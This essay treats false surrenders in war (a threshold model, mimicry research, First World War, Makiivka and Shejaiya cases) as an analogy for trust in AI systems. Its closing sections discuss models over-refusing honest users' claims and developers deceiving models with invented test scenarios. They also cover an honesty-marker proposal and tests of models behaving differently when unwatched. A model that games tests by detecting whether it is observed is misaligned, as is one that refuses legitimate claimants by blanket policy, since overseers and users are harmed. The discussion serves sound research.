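Suppose that each month 100 soldiers would surrender if they were sure to survive. The share who try equals the share of surrenders the enemy accepted the month before, so if the enemy accepted 75%, 75 soldiers try. Captors tolerate different amounts of doubt because they weigh the two possible mistakes in the threshold rule differently. All of them accept surrenders when at least 90% are genuine, and another tenth of them stop for every 4 percentage points below that. Some of the surrendering army's soldiers also fake a fixed number of surrenders each month. The table shows how many genuine surrenders follow.

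| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With 20 fakes a month | 100 | 83 | 77 | 73 | 71 | 70 | 70 | 69 |
| With 25 fakes a month | 100 | 75 | 63 | 54 | 45 | 36 | 23 | 0 |

With 25 fakes, 80% of the first month's surrenders are genuine. That is 10 points too few for every captor to keep accepting them, so a quarter of the captors stop and only 75 soldiers try to surrender in the second month. The same 25 fakes are now a quarter of all surrenders, more captors stop, and by the eighth month nobody surrenders. With 20 fakes, the decline levels off. The tipping point is between 21 and 22 fakes.

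Reducing fake surrenders afterward, even to ten a month, doesn't undo the damage unless something first raises acceptance of surrenders above about 12%, such as an order from the captors' commanders.

The collapse happens only if distrust deters honest senders faster than it deters liars. If it deterred both at the same rate, the 25 fake surrenders would drop to about 19 in the second month, 80% of surrenders would still be genuine, and acceptance would stay at 75%.

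### Cheap talk and warning colors

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the receiver can't check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that such messages can convey less as the interests of sender and receiver move apart, and eventually convey nothing. They also showed that there is always an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores every message. Senders then have no reason to tell the truth, so the receiver is right to ignore them. This can leave everyone worse off, but no receiver can fix it by trusting alone, because liars would fool him.

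Raising one's hands in front of a rifle is dangerous, so it isn't quite cheap talk. But because the danger is similar for an honest soldier and a liar, it does little to help an observer tell them apart.

Biologists have studied a similar problem in animals. Some harmless species have evolved the colors of poisonous ones, as the naturalist Henry Walter Bates described in Amazonian butterflies in 1862. Predators avoid those colors only while enough of the animals with them are dangerous. Jane Brower tested this in 1960 by painting bands on mealworms, making some of the mealworms bitter, and feeding them to starlings. The harmless banded mealworms gained a good deal of protection even when they made up 60% of the total, and a little at 90%.

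In *Frequency-dependent Batesian mimicry* (2001), David Pfennig, William Harcombe and Karin Pfennig put out model snakes, some with the rings of a venomous coral snake. Predators avoided the ringed models only where coral snakes live.

A signal can survive many fakes if ignoring a true one could harm the receiver. A hawk that attacks a real coral snake may die, so it has reason to avoid ringed snakes even if most are harmless. Rescuers answer emergency beacons for a similar reason, although most alerts are false. But a rifleman who shoots a man with a white flag may suffer no harm, so fakes can undermine the flag more easily than a warning color. A soldier who expects the flag to be ignored can also decide not to surrender, whereas a coral snake keeps its rings however predators respond.

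### The captor's dilemma

An army usually gains when its enemies give up, but the soldier who accepts the surrender takes the risk. The historian Niall Ferguson calls this the captor's dilemma. *Niall Ferguson’s Political Economy Approach to Prisoner Taking and Prisoner Killing* (Dollery and Parsons, 2007) summarizes it. A prisoner is useful for information, for labor, as a hostage, and as an example that encourages his comrades to surrender. But he may be bluffing, and someone has to leave the fight to escort him. A soldier who shoots him avoids both problems, but the whole army then faces stiffer resistance.

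Ferguson argues that fear of dying in the attempt to surrender helped keep German and Japanese soldiers fighting in the Second World War long after they could hope to win. The economists Dollery and Parsons find the idea promising but too broad, and conclude that it applies in full only to the Eastern Front. Hundreds of thousands of Axis troops surrendered in North Africa, for example. In the Pacific, American efforts to encourage surrender had little success until the emperor announced Japan's defeat, so Japanese soldiers had other reasons to fight on.

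Dollery and Parsons also object to the name, because both players in a true prisoner's dilemma face the same choice, while a captor and a captive face different ones. They suggest overfishing as another comparison. Each crew gains by catching more, but together they deplete the fish. Similarly, a soldier who refuses a surrender makes the enemy less willing to surrender, which hurts his whole army.

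Commanders can change captors' incentives. Ferguson, in *You don't win wars just by killing people*, describes how the US military offered its soldiers rewards such as ice cream and leave for bringing in Japanese prisoners alive.

### After a false surrender

*The Politics of Surrender* (Cook, 2006) collects accounts by Canadian soldiers of the First World War. In several of them, a false surrender led almost immediately to other men's deaths. At Amiens in August 1918, Germans in one trench waved white flags, then opened fire when the Canadians came forward. When two more white flags went up soon afterward, the Canadians ignored them and killed almost everyone in the trench.

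In that case, the second flags came from the same trench, but at Cagnicourt a few weeks later, the victims were strangers to the men who had faked a surrender. Two machine-gunners gave themselves up, then shot dead the Canadian lieutenant who went to accept their surrender. His men killed them both, then killed a different group of Germans who were trying to surrender. Cook thinks later groups would probably have survived if the machine-gunners had kept to the rules.

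Cook also gives an example of how refusing a surrender can deter others who sincerely want to surrender. Captain George McKean had persuaded the Germans in a dugout to come out when another Canadian shot the first man up the steps. McKean was furious because he expected the rest to stay inside.

Other evidence in the same article counts against a simple spiral of distrust. The most common motive for killing prisoners was revenge, often for a friend who had died minutes earlier in ordinary fighting. Some soldiers wanted revenge for a Canadian whom the Germans had supposedly crucified, a story that the Canadian commander investigated and found untrue. Despite the false surrenders, the Canadians took at least 42,000 prisoners.

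When raised hands no longer seemed enough, German soldiers also made their surrender more convincing by doing things that a man planning an ambush was less likely to do. They came out of dugouts in large groups after the fighting had moved on, and they carried wounded Canadians to the rear. A lieutenant whose unit didn't always take prisoners recalled that Germans who helped the wounded had a chance of getting out safely.

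This record and the events at Goose Green are hard to reconcile with Watts's claim that one act of perfidy can permanently compromise trust between enemies. At Goose Green, enemy fire killed a British lieutenant who had gone to meet a white flag. The next day, his battalion accepted the surrender of about a thousand Argentines.

Trust in surrender signals came closer to collapse in the Pacific war. In August 1942, a patrol of 25 US Marines on Guadalcanal went to look for Japanese troops who supposedly wanted to surrender. Only three survived. The story spread quickly, although the white flag that had encouraged the patrol may have been an ordinary Japanese flag hanging so that its red disc didn't show. The political scientist James Morrow blames Japanese perfidy for American soldiers' later refusal to respect white flags or take prisoners. But racial hatred was common on both sides, and Japanese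 soldiers were trained to see surrender as a disgrace, so false surrenders were at most one cause among several.

These accounts leave little doubt that a false surrender can lead soldiers to kill the next person who surrenders. They don't establish how often this happens, because soldiers wrote down the cases they remembered, and nobody counted the surrenders their units accepted or refused before and after a trick.

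### Reciprocity across ninety years of war

Morrow has the best numbers on a related question, whether one side's abuses lead to abuses by the other. *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow 2009) starts with a model in which soldiers from two armies meet in random pairs and each decides whether to break the rules. Both score 0 if neither does and −1 if both do. A soldier who breaks the rules alone may gain something, and his victim may lose far more than 1.

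If the victim's loss is large enough, a soldier who expects a violation does better to commit one himself. Low and high levels of violation can then both persist, because each produces the expectations that sustain it. Between them is a middle level, which in games of this kind is usually the tipping point. The same two armies could settle at either the low or the high level, depending on what their soldiers expect at the start.

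Morrow then scored how well each side in the interstate wars from the Boxer Rebellion to the 1991 Gulf War complied with the rules on issues such as prisoners, civilians and poison gas. He used four levels, from full compliance to none. In 1,066 comparisons, the two sides were at the same level 54% of the time and within one level more than 90% of the time. That count includes each pair of enemies twice, once from each side, so only half the comparisons are independent. Reciprocity was stronger when both states had ratified the relevant treaty.

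The pattern is strong evidence that enemies' conduct is correlated, but weaker evidence that one side's abuses cause the other's, since a bitter war may make both behave badly. Morrow used statistical methods to reduce this problem and found the same general pattern. But he scored each side's conduct over a whole war, so he can't link a particular violation to a particular response. He says he would have liked a complete list of incidents, but that nobody could compile one. His data also cover the treatment of prisoners in general and don't isolate false surrenders.

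It is hard to separate the causes of the difference in death rates among prisoners in German camps during the Second World War. Chilton notes in *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of Morrow's later book, that about 4% of captured soldiers from Western countries died in the camps, compared with 57% of captured Soviet soldiers. Morrow's explanation is that Germany and the Western powers had ratified the treaty on prisoners and expected each other to follow it, while the Soviet Union had not ratified it. Nazi racial policy toward the Soviets is also a reason to expect a gap. Chilton adds that Morrow's data include only wars between states, which are now less common than civil wars.

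The differences between issues may be the most useful result for other settings. Compliance was best on chemical and biological weapons, which soldiers can use only if their commanders supply them. It was worst on the treatment of civilians and second worst on prisoners, whom any soldier with a rifle can kill. When individuals commit many violations on their own, the enemy can't easily tell whether a few criminals or a policy is responsible, and may retaliate in either case.

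### Makiivka and Shejaiya

In November 2022, Ukrainian soldiers recaptured the village of Makiivka, and videos of Russian soldiers dying there appeared online. The Moscow Times' *Visual Investigation Details Captive Russian Troops’ Deaths By Shooting* (2022) describes one showing ten apparently unarmed Russians lying face down in a farmyard. Another Russian then opened fire on the Ukrainians overseeing the surrender. *Ukraine accuses Russia of #Makiivka perfidy through simulated surrender* (Coynash, 2022) reports that at least 12 Russians died in the incident.

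Experts disagreed about whether the Ukrainians had executed prisoners or defended themselves. The Moscow Times' *Ukraine Denies its Forces Executed Russian Prisoners* (2022) reports that Ukraine's human rights ombudsman said the Russians had staged their surrender and so could not count as prisoners of war. But one man's shots don't prove that the men on the ground had agreed to a trick. He may have acted alone, endangering them as well as the Ukrainians.

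Russian officials accused Ukraine of a war crime without mentioning the man who fired, as the American broadcaster VOA pointed out. Soldiers who heard only their own side's account would learn either that Russians fake surrender or that Ukrainians kill men who give up. So a single ambiguous incident could discourage captors from accepting surrender and soldiers from offering it. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, seems to have feared something similar. The National's *UN video of Ukrainians executing Russian POWs highly likely to be authentic* (2022) quotes him urging both sides to give clear instructions not to retaliate against prisoners. There appear to be no public figures on whether either army took fewer prisoners afterward.

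A year later, fear of a ruse contributed to Israeli troops killing three people they wanted to save. On 15 December 2023, in the Shejaiya district of Gaza City, the troops shot Yotam Haim, Samer Talalka and Alon Shamriz, who had been hostages of Hamas. The three had taken off their shirts, and one carried a white cloth on a stick.

The army published its inquiry two weeks later. It found that soldiers had missed two earlier signals because they suspected a trap:

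- On 10 December, soldiers heard people in a building call for help in Hebrew and took this for an attempt to lure them into an ambush.
- On 14 December, a drone filmed signs on a building that read "SOS" and "Help, 3 hostages". Troops suspected that the building contained explosives.

On the 15th, a soldier identified the three men as a threat and fired, killing two of them. The third fled into a building. The commander ordered the troops to hold their fire and called to the man to come out. He did, but two soldiers who hadn't heard the order over the noise of a tank shot him.

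The inquiry is good evidence that expecting a ruse can lead soldiers to reject true signals, and it rests on more than one person's memory. It doesn't establish how common real ruses were, or whether the soldiers would have held their fire if they hadn't feared one. The shooting broke the army's rules, and poor visibility and bad communication played a part. An inquiry this detailed probably exists only because the dead were Israelis. To get troops to honor the signal again, the army's chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, told them afterward that they also must not shoot Gazans who come out with a white flag to surrender.

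### Surrendering to a machine

Ukraine has tried to make surrender safer for both sides by using drones. In late 2022, its army published instructions for Russians who wanted to surrender to a drone. In May 2023, near Bakhmut, a Russian soldier signaled to a drone that he wanted to surrender. Its operators dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, and he walked behind it to the Ukrainian lines. In July 2025, a Ukrainian brigade said it had taken prisoners using only drones and ground robots.

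If the soldier is lying, the operator may lose a drone but not his life. The operator can therefore accept a surrender that a rifleman would consider too risky, and can watch the soldier for longer before deciding. But many attack drones fly only once and reach their target within seconds of finding it. Their operators have little time to notice a gesture and may have nobody nearby to take a prisoner.

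A weapon that chooses its own targets would have to recognize surrender without an operator. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow thought armies may ethically use such weapons even if the weapons can't recognize surrender reliably, when there is only a short time between launch and impact, since the target would have little chance to surrender anyway. Weapons that hunt for long periods would remain controversial until they could recognize surrender reliably.

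A machine can recognize raised hands more easily than it can infer what the person intends, because the cues to intent differ between armies and a liar can copy them. An army could distribute a radio beacon that means "I surrender", but then soldiers without one would be in more danger, and anyone who captured one could use it to fake surrender to every machine that accepts the signal. However, if a robot operates alone and no troops depend on it for protection, nobody dies when it accepts a false surrender, so its designers could have it accept doubtful surrenders that no commander could fairly ask a rifleman to accept.

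### One rule for millions of conversations

In the First World War, one Canadian company might refuse prisoners while its neighbor took hundreds. The captors in the numerical example also differed, so acceptance declined gradually. An AI developer, however, can set a single policy for everyone who writes to its model. If the share of honest claims falls just below the share that policy requires, the model refuses every claimant at once.

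When a phrase stops working for liars, it also stops working for honest users, and both soon learn this.

Honest users may keep making claims even when they are distrusted, because typing a claim takes almost no effort. A locksmith who gets no help after stating her trade may read online that novelists get better answers and say that she is writing a novel. She still means no harm, but her claim is now false. The share of true claims therefore falls even if the number of burglars stays the same.

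Others may learn to leave out their role or authorization, since mentioning it made some models refuse more often in the tests described earlier. The model would then have less information about them. But there is little public evidence on how users adapt to refusals over time. Many can't tell whether a model refused because of their claim, their question or random variation between answers, which would slow their learning.

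Central control also makes a broken convention easier to restore. A developer can make every copy of a model start honoring a low-stakes claim at once, and keep doing so long enough for honest users to notice, while a rifleman can't restart a convention alone. In this way a model's policy is more like the rules on chemical weapons, where a few people decide what everyone does, than the rules on prisoners. But the developer, unlike a commander, often never learns which claims were true.

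Sometimes it is better for people to stop using a signal. Suppose an agent never acts on the words "is authorized" but always asks the dashboard's owner. Colleagues will learn to write to the owner first or to name her in their request, so a claim that the agent can check replaces the bare one. People who have only their word to offer, such as the tenant who has lost her keys, lose more when it is no longer accepted.

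### When the developer sends the signal

Developers also need models to believe them, for example, when they tell a model that a server belongs to a real company, that a task has ended, or that the model can report a problem without penalty. But developers often tell models things that aren't true. They invent companies, emergencies and secret documents to see what a model will do, and they use similar scenarios in training.

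A model that has seen thousands of invented emergencies may learn that emergencies are usually invented. Anthropic's security incidents, in which models too readily believed they were in a simulation, are at best indirect evidence of this, because the company sincerely believed its mistaken statement. Even so, a developer who fakes many signals can hardly expect a model to be certain that the next one is real.

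In *Being honest with AIs* (2025), the researcher Lukas Finnveden proposed a marker, a string of text that a company promises to use only when it is being honest. The company could still invent test scenarios if it left the marker out of them. One of his aims was to let people make credible offers to an AI system whose goals differ from theirs, such as a reward for revealing those goals. Without some way to make the offer credible, it looks to the system like another test.

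Keeping promises could also build credibility. In early 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic offered Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to its training. In some versions they also offered compensation, and they later followed through. Later models' training data can include accounts of this, but it can also include many fictional offers.

Someone other than the company could type the marker. To prevent this, the company can remove the marker from users' messages, web pages and tool output before the model reads them, much as OpenAI's channels prevent an email from passing as a system message. This protects a model that runs on the company's own computers, but not one that a thief has copied or that the company has published for anyone to run.

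The marker would also rule out some tests. A company couldn't use it to tell a model falsely that nobody is watching, even though the result might be revealing. Researchers could sometimes make the statement true instead, for example by making the model an offer and honoring it. That is slower and more expensive, and researchers can't safely create some dangerous situations for real.

Honest people also make mistakes. If Anthropic had put a marker in front of its mistaken statement that the models had no internet access, it would have misled the models without breaking its promise to be honest. The company could reserve the marker for facts that a second person has checked, or for promises about its own future conduct, which it controls.

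Like a credential, a marker may also cast doubt on statements that lack it. A model that knows its developer marks important truths may assume that an unmarked warning about a real server is fictional. The developer would reduce this problem by using the marker only for a few kinds of statement and explaining this in training. The model should still treat unmarked harm as possibly real.

The hardest objection is that nearly all of a model's evidence about the marker comes from the company that trained it. A dishonest company could train a model to trust the marker and then use it to lie, and from inside a conversation this would look the same as honest use. Outside auditors could log every marked statement and publish any that proved false. That would give people a reason to believe the company, and might eventually give models one, if reports from several independent auditors reached their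 training data. Until then, a model's trust in the marker would depend mostly on how the company had trained the model.

### Records that would settle the question

For surrender, researchers need a chronological list of attempts, including successful ones. Drones now film much of the fighting in Ukraine, so unedited footage could provide this list. Researchers could compare how often a unit accepted surrenders in the weeks before and after a false one, and whether acceptance changed over the same period in similar units that hadn't heard about the trick. They would also have to check whether fewer enemies tried to surrender to the deceived unit. Armies are reluctant to publish evidence of their own crimes, but they might show it in confidence to a body such as the ICRC.

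A developer could test whether false scenarios make models distrustful by training several copies of a small model that differ only in how many of their training scenarios contain false statements from the developer. It could then tell each copy true things that would be harmful to ignore, with and without a marker, and measure how often the copy acts on them. If the copies behaved alike, developers could worry less that their test scenarios cause distrust.

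A developer could also study users directly. It could pick a claim for which a wrong answer does little harm. For several months, its model would readily honor that claim in some countries, chosen at random, and ignore it in others. Countries that don't share a language would work best, since tips would spread slowly between them. In each country, the developer would pay a random sample of users to prove what they had said about themselves, and promise not to punish anyone who admitted lying. Many liars would still decline, so the developer would also need testers whose true roles it already knew.

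The results would show how quickly honest people and liars stop making a claim that no longer works. If liars stop at least as quickly, refusing a claim harms mainly the person refused. If honest people stop first, each refusal also makes the next true claim harder to believe. A developer should count that harm when deciding how doubtful a claim its model may accept.
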